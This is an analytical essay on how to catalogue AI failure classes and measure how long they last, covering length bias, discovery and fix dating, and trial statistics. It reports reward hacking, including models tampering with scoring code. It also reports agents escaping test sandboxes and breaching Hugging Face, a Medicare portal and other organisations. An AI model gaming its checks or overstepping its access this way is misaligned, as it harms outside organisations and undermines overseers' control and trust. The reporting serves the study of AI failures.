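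Hisano and Sornette (2012) were more pessimistic about what such data can show. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, they could not reject a constant rate of proof of 1% a year, which implies an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of about 69 years, well below Bergal's 117. But they had too few data, and conditions had changed too much, for them to draw a meaningful conclusion. The number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially, which hides the true distribution of waiting times.

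The number of people studying AI has grown much faster. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) counted 52 medical papers on language models in the first quarter of 2023 and 2,346 in the second quarter of 2026. A failure discovered in 2026 therefore has many more researchers studying it than one discovered in 2023, so a compiler who pools the two years would average over quite different conditions.

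### How length bias doubled survival with dementia

Researchers have estimated the size of this bias for dementia. Earlier studies had estimated median survival after the onset of symptoms at 5 to 9.3 years, mostly by following people who already had the disease. Wolfson, Wolfson and colleagues suspected in *A reevaluation of the duration of survival after the onset of dementia* (2001) that these figures were too high. A study that began in 1991 could include someone who developed dementia in 1988 and lived until 1998, but not someone who fell ill on the same day and died in 1990.

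The researchers used the Canadian Study of Health and Aging, which screened a random sample of 10,263 people aged 65 or over in 1991 and 1992 and found 1,132 with dementia. They dated onset from the first visit to a doctor about memory problems. If nobody knew that date, they used the time when the problems first affected daily life, and failing that, the reported duration. They then checked who was still alive in 1996. They excluded people with other types of dementia, people without an onset date and two extreme cases, which left 821 people.

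Without correction, median survival was 6.60 years (95% confidence interval 6.22 to 7.09), well within the range of the earlier studies. After a statistical correction for late entry, it was 3.33 years (2.66 to 4.00). Both calculations used the same people and dates, so the whole difference came from allowing for those who had died too early to take part.

Later studies support the direction of this correction more clearly than its size. *Survival times in people with dementia* avoided the problem by enrolling people before they fell ill. According to NEJM Clinician, it followed 13,004 older people in England and Wales for 14 years. The 438 who developed dementia had a median survival of 4.5 years. A later meta-analysis of 261 studies, also summarised by NEJM Clinician, found a median of 4.8 years after diagnosis. Both medians are higher than 3.33 years. Age may explain part of the gap, since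 the Canadian participants were almost 84 on average when the study began, and survival falls steeply with age at onset.

*Is Dementia More Fatal Than Previously Estimated?* compared new and existing cases within one population. Over two years, the hazard ratio for death, which measures how much dementia raises the risk of dying, was about three times as high among the new cases, even though their dementia was milder. In separate studies, the ratios had tended to be lower for new cases (1.7 to 3.1) than for existing ones (2.2 to 6.3). The comparison within one population is better evidence because separate studies may differ in more than how they enrolled people.

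Length bias can also make something look like a cause when it isn't. According to *Tutorials in population neuroimaging*, many studies in the 1990s seemed to show that smoking protected people against Alzheimer's disease. Smokers who developed the disease died earlier, so researchers who sampled living patients found fewer smokers.

The same could happen with AI failures. Suppose all eight short-lived classes in the earlier example concern code and both long-lived ones concern tone. A list of open failures would then contain 4 coding failures and 16 tone failures. A reader might conclude that models are good at code and bad at tone, even though testers discover four times as many coding failures as tone failures.

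### Famous repairs, outdated tests and faults that never leave the laboratory

Some failures, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry", stay famous after developers have fixed them. Someone listing failures from memory may enter one of these as still open, which makes its recorded lifetime too long. If they check and enter it as fixed, the list gains a short lifetime that it would have missed had the failure been obscure. This partly offsets the bias towards long-lived failures, by an unknown amount.

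Research papers cause a related problem because many describe models that developers have since replaced. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. For 12,668 of them, they could compare the best model in the paper with the strongest one available at the time of testing. They measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

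The size of that gap is uncertain because fewer than one in five papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a comparable score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

In 185 of 3,868 papers from 2026, the best model tested was GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, or something older. Only 33 of these named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others listed the model only as "ChatGPT", which the analysis counted as GPT-3.5, so the true total may be lower than 185.

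Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. A compiler who relies on abstracts could therefore record a failure as open in 2026 because a 2023 model showed it, adding three years to its lifetime. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they cannot say how many of the reported failures still occur. They also found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, so compilers have no reason to distrust reports of failure more than reports of success.

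Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a similar delay in medicine. In early 2023, papers were published an average of about four months after the release of the newest model they named. By mid-2026, the average had risen to eighteen months. Randomised trials, usually the strongest kind of medical evidence, tested some of the oldest models. Of the trials that named a model, 62% used a family that its developer had discontinued, compared with 16% of preprints (papers released before peer review). Among studies of models still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs, although only 22 trials were in this group. The delay therefore seems to come more from the choice of model than from the slowness of trials.

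A model's name may not identify the version that researchers tested. Zhang (2026) objected in *Same Name, Moving Target* that a review of mental health research had combined results for "GPT-4" although OpenAI had changed the model behind that name. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), who wrote the review, agreed in *Authors' Reply* that this was an important problem and said they had recorded versions and test dates where the original studies gave them. Without those details, someone compiling failures cannot tell whether two reports about "GPT-4" concern one long-lived failure or a failure that went away and came back.

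Discarding every paper about an old model would be a mistake, as a dispute over one study of health advice shows. The Oxford University study found that members of the public often got poor results when they consulted chatbots about medical scenarios. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) cited the study as an example of outdated research, because it tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and ChatGPT had since moved to GPT-5.2.

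Reiter (2026), in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, agreed that ranking three obsolete models was of little use but found their shared failure very interesting. All three did much better when they received the scenario directly than when a person had to explain it to them. A weakness common to several developers' models may come from the technology itself. Reiter accepted that a newer model might do better, but said that anyone who claims this needs solid experimental data. A claim that the failure has persisted needs such data too. A catalogue should therefore record the Oxford finding with the models' names and the test date, and list the failure's status as unknown until somebody tests a current model.

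Failures that a developer finds and fixes before release are the hardest to count, because outsiders seldom hear of them. They are probably also among the shortest-lived. Suppose that, in the earlier example, developers find ten more classes a year internally and fix each in a tenth of a year. The true mean lifetime is then (20 + 1) / 20, or about 1.05 years, roughly half the 2.0 years that a perfect public record would give. No public source can correct this bias, but a catalogue can limit its claims to failures that people outside the developer were able to observe in released systems.

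### Three fairer ways to choose failures

An *inception cohort* is a group of failure classes that all enter the catalogue at discovery, before anyone knows how long they will last. Compilers can build one retrospectively from dated sources. They choose a year and a set of sources, such as every system card (a developer's report on a new model's tests and known faults), every paper at certain conferences or every bug report for one product. They then enter every failure class that those sources document for the first time, however dull, and only afterwards find out what happened to each. Some existing collections come close, such as the tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones.

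A cohort from 2024 would have 21 to 33 months of history by October 2026. In the invented example, that is long enough to see all eight short-lived classes fixed and both long-lived ones still open, which gives the correct median.

The main cost is labour, since somebody has to read every source and reconstruct what happened to failures that nobody else followed. Four biases can remain:

- **Choice of source.** Developers decide what goes into a system card, researchers tend to publish striking results, and users report what they can see. Using several kinds of source helps, but a failure missing from all of them stays missing.
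- **Old failures in new documents.** A system card from 2024 may discuss invented facts, which people had noticed years earlier. If compilers enter every failure the card mentions, they are partly sampling open failures again, and length bias returns. They need to keep only those with no earlier record.
- **Hindsight.** Compilers already know which failures of 2024 became famous and may look harder for those. Fixing the list of sources in advance reduces the risk.
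- **Small numbers.** If each class has a 20% chance of being long-lived, about one cohort of ten in nine will contain no long-lived class at all. Several years of cohorts are safer than one.

Randomly sampling an archive takes less work because compilers trace only the cases they draw. They might pick 100 of the 1,460 incidents that Mengesha and colleagues counted in the AI Incident Database. But a random sample of reports favors long-lived failures, because they produce more reports. If every open class in the example generated one report a month, a short-lived class would leave 6 reports and a long-lived one 96. Four-fifths of the reports would then concern long-lived classes, the same share as in the list of open failures. Compilers can correct this by drawing only from the first report of each class, or by weighting each class they draw by one divided by its number of reports. Either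 correction requires them to find all the reports from the class.

Neither correction helps with a failure so brief that nobody reported it, and conspicuous failures will still be more likely to enter the archive. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) applies the mathematics of length bias to the gaps in a model's knowledge. It treats knowledge as points along a line and users' tasks as landing anywhere on it, so more tasks land in wide gaps than in narrow ones. An archive of user complaints will therefore tend to over-represent failures that many different prompts can trigger. If those failures are also harder to fix, which seems plausible but nobody has shown, the archive will overstate lifetimes even after the correction for repeated reports.

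Enrolment going forward means recording each new failure as people discover it and following it from then on. Compilers can write down the evidence, the model version and the date while all three are easy to find, and they cannot be influenced by outcomes that have not happened yet. But this method is slow. The study in England and Wales followed about 30 people for every case of dementia it found, and it took 14 years. Compilers who started a catalogue today would learn within a year about failures that last six months, but would know little about those that last eight years until the 2030s.

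Some bias would remain even then. *Survival times in people with dementia* points out that a study enrolling new cases must still decide when the disease began, since first symptoms, first consultation and diagnosis can give different dates. Dating the start of an AI failure poses the same problem. Publicity can also bias the results. A developer may repair a failure sooner once it appears in a public catalogue, which is good for users but makes the recorded lifetimes unrepresentative of unlisted failures. The catalogue's compilers could test for this by keeping a random half of new entries private for a year, provided that the failures are harmless enough to withhold.

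For a first catalogue, cohorts from past years provide the most information for the effort, because their failures have already had time to be fixed. Compilers can also start enrolling new failures as they are discovered, with little extra effort per failure. They can then compare the share of classes fixed within a year of discovery in the two groups. If the share is much higher among the newly enrolled failures, repairs may have become faster, or the older sources may have missed many short-lived failures.

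## Dating the discovery of a failure

An inception cohort enrols each failure class at discovery, but discovery is rarely a single event. Someone may predict the failure before any system shows it, a developer's staff may see it months before they tell anyone, and researchers may name it long after the first published example. These events can be decades apart, so a measured lifetime may depend more on which one counts as the discovery than on how quickly anyone fixed the failure.

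### Seven possible starting points

| Starting event | What a lifetime counted from it measures |
|---|---|
| Theoretical prediction: someone argues that the failure will occur | How long developers have had a warning |
| Onset: the earliest system shows the failure | How long the fault has existed |
| First private observation: someone sees it but does not publish | How long the finder has known |
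| First public demonstration: someone publishes evidence | How long anyone could have worked on a repair |
| First independent replication: a second group finds it too | How long the evidence has rested on more than one group |
| Naming: researchers adopt a common term | How long the field has treated it as one problem |
| First harm in use: someone outside the tests suffers from it | How long the public has borne the cost |

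The events often happen in this order, but a failure can, for example, harm people before it has a name. The first private observation corresponds to the birth date in RAND's study of exploits.

The date a failure was first predicted is a poor start date for its lifetime. Many predicted failures never occur, and someone who searches for predictions after a failure has appeared will usually find one vague enough to fit. The date is still worth recording because it shows whether developers had a warning.

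### Reward hacking, from 1960 to 2026

In *reward hacking*, a system gets a high score in a way that its designers did not intend and would reject if they saw it. By that definition, the class has a long history.

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people who give a machine a purpose must be sure it is the purpose they really want. His article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, was about automation in general, so someone applying a strict standard might not count the warning as a prediction of reward hacking.

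In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko invented rules of thumb and rated each one by the discoveries it had contributed to. One rule earned a very high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Accounts of this were in print by 1984. Lenat must have noticed it earlier, but the exact day would be hard to establish now. Onset could be earlier still if an older program did something similar.

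In 1994, Karl Sims described simulated creatures he had evolved to move quickly. Tall ones could reach high speeds by falling over, and others exploited errors in the simulated physics. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program they had trained to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving closer and did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles. The bicycle result counts as independent replication if a second group may use a different system, but not if it has to repeat the first group's experiment.

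Amodei, Olah and colleagues brought the term "reward hacking" into common use in June 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which lists it as one of five practical research problems. They imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it shuts its eyes. That December, OpenAI described a program that played a boat-racing game by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets without finishing the race. A compiler who dated the class from its naming would treat the boat program as one of the first cases, although the bicycle program had done much the same 18 years earlier.

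The examples from language models came later. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that training models too much against a learned score raised the score but produced summaries that people liked less. In September 2024, OpenAI's system card for o1 described a model that got the answer to a cybersecurity test through a fault in the test's setup. In February 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that the model sometimes wrote code to satisfy particular tests without solving the general problem. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 and other recent models had cheated on its tasks, in some cases by interfering with the code that scored them.

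Reward hacking was still an open class in August 2026. A heading in OpenAI's technical report on its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describes it as "a common problem in training and evaluations".

The date of the first harm in use is the hardest to settle. One candidate is 2025, when programmers suffered a small harm by receiving code that passed its tests but did not work. Critics of social media might choose the 2010s, when recommendation systems maximised clicks at the expense of what users valued, but the companies wanted clicks. The Hugging Face break-in harmed another company, but it happened during a test, not in ordinary use.

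| Starting event | Date for reward hacking | Years open by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical prediction | 1960 | 66 |
| Onset | Early 1980s or before | At least 42 |
| First private observation | Early 1980s | At least 42 |
| First public demonstration | By 1984 | 42 |
| First independent replication | 1994 | 32 |
| Naming | 2016 | 10 |
| First harm in use | 2025, on one reading | Under 2 |

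Moving the start date from the first row to the last shortens the lifetime by more than 64 years. Part of that gap exists because the class is so broad that Eurisko and Claude have little in common beyond meeting its membership rule. If the class is split into parent and child records, reward hacking by language-model agents, which act through tools as well as writing answers, becomes a child that starts in 2024 or 2025. The choice of event then matters less, but it can still lengthen or shorten the lifetime by most of a year.

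### Weeks and months between occurrence and disclosure

Several incidents of 2026 have unusually complete dates. In June, OpenAI asked an internal model to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. When the model had difficulty finding the figure, it gained access to non-public files in a statistics service of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms unauthorised access to Australian government websites in June. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of that statement, adds that the company began reviewing earlier runs after the Hugging Face incident and identified the activity during that review, in mid-August.

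Reports differ on the date of the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gives 18 June. Its later timeline, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament and puts the breach at about four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time. That was still 18 June in UTC, so a catalogue should state its time zone.

According to the same timeline, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also gave 10 September as the date of the first notification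 when he announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI explained the four weeks between finding the breach and reporting it by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the later statement, as IT-Online reproduces it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A catalogue should keep each dated account of an incident.

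Anthropic also found its incidents retrospectively, by reviewing 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the company stopped such tests on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July but was still trying to reach one of them when it published its findings on 30 July. The findings appeared on Anthropic's own blog, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026).

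In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models had reached the open internet from a supposedly isolated test environment by 26 May, and an internal team noticed at the time, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The break-in followed in July. The table dates this case from the first internet access.

| | Anthropic's evaluations | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI and Medicare |
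|---|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | April | By 26 May | 19 June |
| Developer noticed | 24 July | About 26 May | By 12 August |
| Public disclosure | 30 July | 21 July | 24 September |
| Occurrence to notice | 85 to 114 days | Apparently short | At most 54 days |
| Notice to disclosure | 6 days | About 56 days | At least 43 days |

These are lags for single incidents, and an incident would date the discovery of a class only if it were the first of its kind. It is also unclear whether all three belong to one class. Anthropic called its incidents closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because its prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

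Delays of this size hardly affect the measured lifetime of a class that stays open for ten years, but they can greatly distort a short one. Suppose a developer sees a failure on 1 June, repairs it on 1 July and publishes an account on 1 August. Its lifetime is 30 days if counted from private observation and minus 31 days if counted from public disclosure. A catalogue that counts from public dates should report the number of negative lifetimes separately, because averaging them in makes no sense and dropping them without comment hides the fastest repairs.

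The Hugging Face case also shows why the catalogue has to define what counts as observing a failure. OpenAI later accepted that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Private observation dates from May if seeing the failure is enough, but could be as late as July if somebody must also have recognised how serious it was.

Changes in the law may also affect these dates. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that companies could decide for themselves whether to report breaches by their agents. The government plans to make reporting compulsory. If companies then disclose failures sooner but take as long as before to repair them, lifetimes counted from disclosure will grow, and a reader could mistake earlier disclosure for slower repair.

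### How software studies separate the stages

Software researchers can avoid some of this confusion by timing each stage. GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2020) used data from more than 45,000 active software projects on the company's code-hosting platform. A vulnerability typically went undetected for 218 weeks. Fixing it then took 4.4 weeks, and alerting users took another 10. Projects that applied the fix typically took one more week to do so.

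The typical flaw lasted about a month from its disclosure to the release of a fix, but just over four years, about fifty times as long, when counted from its introduction. Someone could use the same data to praise the speed of repair, by citing the first figure, or to criticise the quality of testing, by citing the second.

GitHub acknowledges in a footnote to its report that the 218-week figure probably skews long. Many advisories list a flaw as affecting a certain version "and before", and GitHub included all those earlier versions even though the faulty code was often added much later. The one-week figure for applying a fix covers only the fastest quarter of active repositories, and projects had resolved only about 30% of alerts a month after receiving them.

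In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) studied vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries, which are shared code for securing communications. They avoided software whose records routinely listed every earlier version as affected, and they dropped vulnerabilities with only one listed version, because they had found both patterns to be almost always wrong. This left 201 vulnerabilities in three libraries. The median time from the release of the first affected version to the release of the patch was 4.18 years overall, 1.65 years for GnuTLS and 12.43 years for Mozilla NSS.

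Blessing and colleagues call these figures lower bounds for two reasons. Many users keep running old versions after a patch exists, as with ChatGPT's voice mode, which still ran an older model. The sample also leaves out flaws that nobody has found and reported yet.

GitHub's 218 weeks also come to 4.18 years, but the match is a coincidence. GitHub's interval ends at disclosure and is probably too long, whereas the cryptographic interval ends at the patch and, according to Blessing and colleagues, is too short. The two studies also cover different software.

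Blessing and colleagues start counting a flaw's lifetime at release because attackers can exploit it only once the code is available. They distinguish this exploitable lifetime from the time the flaw spends in the source code. Release is a less reliable starting point for AI. The model that entered the Medicare service was for internal use only, yet it affected an outside organisation.

### Finding the onset with archived models

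GitHub also tested old code with a new tool, CodeQL, which searches source code for likely vulnerabilities. It ran the same CodeQL queries on successive versions of several thousand popular projects over five years, so better detection in later years could not distort the trend. A line of code written in 2020 was as likely to introduce a vulnerability as one written in 2016.

A catalogue's testers can do the same with AI models by running the probe set they wrote for a newly discovered failure on older models under the same conditions. If a developer's 2023 model shows the failure and its 2022 model does not, the onset for that developer lies between the two releases. Testers should still try models from before 2022, since a failure can disappear and come back.

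A clean result means little if the probe set is small. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the highest rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence. Fifty clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about 6%, and testers need about 300 clean runs to rule out a rate of 1%.

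An old model may also pass a test because it lacks the abilities that the failure requires. A model that cannot edit files cannot tamper with its own tests, so its clean record on reward hacking is no evidence of what it would do if it could edit them. Conversely, an early model may fail a letter-counting test because it did not understand the question. Control tasks help to separate these cases by checking that the model can follow the instructions and use the tools.

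All this requires models that testers can still run. Anyone who kept a copy of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer publishes, can test it years later. A closed model runs only where its developer allows, so outsiders cannot test it once the developer retires it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models. That would let the company date a failure's onset itself, but outsiders would still depend on its cooperation.

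Stored transcripts can partly substitute for testing a retired closed model. Anthropic found its April incident by rereading old runs, and OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. Transcripts can prove that a model showed a failure, but they seldom rule one out, because they cover only the tasks the model received. Onset dates for retired closed models will therefore tend to be too late, which would make failures seem more recent in closed models than in open ones.

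### Recording two dates and choosing one for the headline

The headline lifetime should start at the first public demonstration, because outsiders can check that date and could have worked on the problem from then on. The first private observation would be fairer for judging how quickly a developer acts, but developers seldom reveal it. Counting from the public date favours developers who delay disclosure, so the catalogue should print the private date, when known, next to the headline figure.

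People can still disagree about which demonstration came first, often because they require different amounts of evidence. Compilers should record the earliest and latest dates they could defend, with the evidence for each.

| Failure class | Earliest defensible date | Latest defensible date | Time open by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking by any system | 1984: accounts of Eurisko | 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the boat race | 10 to 42 years |
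| Reward hacking by language-model agents | September 2024: o1 system card | June 2025: METR's tests | 16 to 25 months |

Compilers need a single figure for the headline and should choose it by the same standard of evidence for every class. If one published example is enough, the two classes start in 1984 and September 2024. Compilers can then recalculate every average and comparison using the earliest date for every class, and again using the latest. A finding that coding failures outlast factual ones, for example, would deserve little trust if it held for only one set of dates.

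## Deciding when a failure counts as fixed

Setting a fix date is harder than setting a discovery date, because one wrong answer can show that a failure exists, but no number of right answers can show that it is gone. People also argue more about fix dates, because they use "fixed" for at least five different claims.

### Five claims behind one word

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What may still be wrong |
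|---|---|---|
| The known example passes | The original prompt, run many times on the new model | The developer may have trained the model on that prompt |
| Unseen variants pass | New test items that fit the membership rule and that the developer has not seen | Users may ask in ways the items do not cover |
| The rate in use is below a threshold | A random sample of real use, scored by the same rule | Users may have stopped asking, so the failure has fewer chances to appear |
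| The cause is gone | Experiments on the model's training or internal workings | A different cause may produce the same symptom |
| The repair lasts and spreads | Repeated tests of later generations and of other developers' models | The next model may bring the failure back |

Any of these can be true while others are false. For example, o1-preview answered the strawberry question correctly even though the cause of the failure, tokenization, remained. A failure with several causes can also persist after one of them is removed. If several changes together made GPT-4o flatter its users, as OpenAI suspected, undoing one of them might have left much of the flattery in place.

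Which claims someone can check also depends on what they have access to. Anyone with access to a model can run the known example or write new variants, but usually only the developer has a representative sample of real conversations. Studying the causes of a failure requires the model's weights or a smaller model trained for the purpose.

A catalogue should record the five claims separately, each with a date, a result and the tester's name. Many fields will stay blank, but the blanks are useful because they let readers see what nobody has checked. The best headline fix date is the day the model first passed on unseen variants, because outsiders can verify that claim and it concerns the whole class instead of one famous prompt. Requiring proof that the cause is gone would leave almost every record open, even for failures that users no longer encounter.

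### How many clean trials are enough?

"Unseen variants pass" needs a number, since a model that fails once in 200 attempts will often get through 50 without a mistake. As when testing archived models, n independent trials with no failures put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate p. The 3 comes from taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, since ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p.

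| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a tester then needs about 474 trials in total to bring it down to 1%.

When a failure is rare, a test with no failures may not show that anything has changed. If the old model failed in 0.5% of cases, it would have a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without failing, so the same result from its successor is weak evidence of a repair. Testers should run the same items on the old model and use enough of them that it would almost certainly fail at least once.

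Repeated testing also weakens the evidence that a clean run provides. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of passing 300 trials, but if a developer tests ten equally faulty versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A catalogue that uses the first clean run as the fix date will include some fixes that never happened. Most of these can be removed by deciding in advance to require a second clean run on fresh items.

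The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Running 30 prompts ten times each gives 300 results, but if each prompt always produces the same outcome, only 30 of those results are independent and the bound is close to 10%. Scoring errors can also raise the bound: if the scorer misses a fifth of all failures, 300 trials with no detected failures bound the rate at 1.25% instead of 1%.

A test measures the failure rate only on inputs like the ones it contains, however many trials are run. Suppose the probe set contains only short questions, but 5% of real use is conversations that last for hours. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate on short questions is probably below 1%, but the rate in long conversations could be as high as 100%. In the worst case, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Ten times as many clean trials on short questions would lower that only to 5.1%.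 Testing fifty long conversations would reduce the uncertainty more than testing thousands more short questions, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty is about long conversations.

### The reversal curse: largely solved or fundamental?

At least one university course taught in 2026 lists the reversal curse as largely solved, while Song and colleagues presented it as a fundamental failure that same year. Both judgments are defensible because they are based on different tests.

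In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on invented facts about invented celebrities. The largest model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time when the training sentences put the description first, but 0% of the time when they put the name first. In the second case, it rated the correct name no more likely than a random one. Larger models, paraphrased sentences and extra examples of other facts in both orders made no difference.

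The same paper contains two other tests, with milder results. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, with a question counted as answered if at least one of ten attempts was right. Berglund and colleagues called this evidence tentative because they did not know what text GPT-4 had learned from. In the other test, the prompt itself contained the fact, and models could reverse it without difficulty, so there was no failure to fix by that measure.

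A current chatbot could pass the celebrity test for reasons that have little to do with learning. It may search the web, which puts the fact into its prompt. Its training data may include text written since 2023 that states the best-known example, Tom Cruise and his mother, in both directions. It may also work out the answer by trying names.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, studied that last possibility with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They taught it facts about invented celebrities and then trained it to reason at length before answering. For 30 people whose names had always come before their descriptions in training, they gave it the description and asked for the name. A version with ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts. The reasoning version did clearly better. It recalled one person after another and checked whether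 each description matched, which only requires going from name to description, the direction it had learned. In one successful case it went through well over a dozen wrong candidates.

This works only if the right name comes up as a candidate. The experiment made that easier by using a list of 120 names and training the model to produce names from it at random. The model also made mistakes when checking candidates. Its accuracy stayed well below its accuracy with all the facts in its prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) had found the same advantage for facts in the prompt, though it was smaller when the facts consisted of nonsense words.

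Changes to training can close the gap in behaviour without removing what looks like the cause. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested methods that hide words in a sentence and train the model to restore them. On the invented celebrities, accuracy in the reverse direction rose from near zero to 86.4% for one kind of model and 45.0% for another. When training never required the model to restore the name from the description, accuracy fell to 0% on every dataset where they could run this check. The internal representations of a fact and its reverse also remained far apart, as if the model had stored two separate facts. The models were small, and the measurements would have missed a complicated link between the two representations. But a model that stores each direction separately will presumably fail on any fact it was trained on in only one direction.

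Calling the reversal curse "fundamental" may still be too strong. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, showed that a standard transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can learn to reverse facts if each person and relation is a single symbol instead of a name made of tokens. They then modified the design, and it reversed many facts with names too, without the specially prepared training data that most earlier remedies need. They used small models and artificial facts, so their results show that a repair is possible, but not that any released model has one.

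| Condition of the test | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is in the prompt | Models reverse it | Not a failure |
| Training included both directions | Models usually answer | Outside the class |
| Training included one direction; reasoning allowed | Better than chance, worse than with the fact in the prompt | Reduced |
| Training included one direction; no reasoning | Near zero | Open |

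A catalogue should make the last two rows child records of one parent. The strictest version had been open for 37 months by October 2026, counting from September 2023. The probe set also needs careful wording, because swapping the two halves of a sentence does not always give a valid inverse, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. "Daphne is a director" does not imply that any director someone mentions is Daphne, so a model is right to refuse to reverse that sentence.

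### A bet on pictures

People who expect a dispute can agree on a criterion beforehand. In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter $100 that AI would master composition in images by June 2025, according to his Astral Codex Ten post *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. The image generator DALL·E 2 could draw the objects in a request but often put them in the wrong places or gave one object's features to another. Alexander thought a few months of research might solve the problem, while the commenter thought a true solution would need something close to general intelligence.

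According to Surge AI, a data-labelling company, the terms consisted of five prompts. One asked for a stained-glass library scene in which a raven holding a key perched on a woman's shoulder. A model had ten tries at each prompt and needed to produce one accurate image for at least three of the five.

Alexander claimed victory that September in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, but raters at Surge AI disagreed. On the prediction site Metaculus, the community forecast for *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) then put the chance of a win that year at 90%, with Surge AI's Edwin Chen as the judge. No model won that year, and in January 2024 Chen reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that two of the leading image generators still fell short.

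About two and a half years into the bet, the informal post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* credited Google's model with passing four of the five prompts, all but the raven, using four images for each instead of ten. Alexander (2025) announced in July 2025 that ChatGPT 4o had met the terms, and the writer Gwern, acting as judge, agreed. Counted from the bet, the failure lasted three months by Alexander's first judgement, about 30 months by the informal check and about three years by the judge's decision.

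In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had strong grounds for saying he had won the specific bet, but denied that this settled the problem of composition. A model had passed the known examples, and the dispute had moved to unseen variants. The five prompts had been public for three years, long enough to enter training data.

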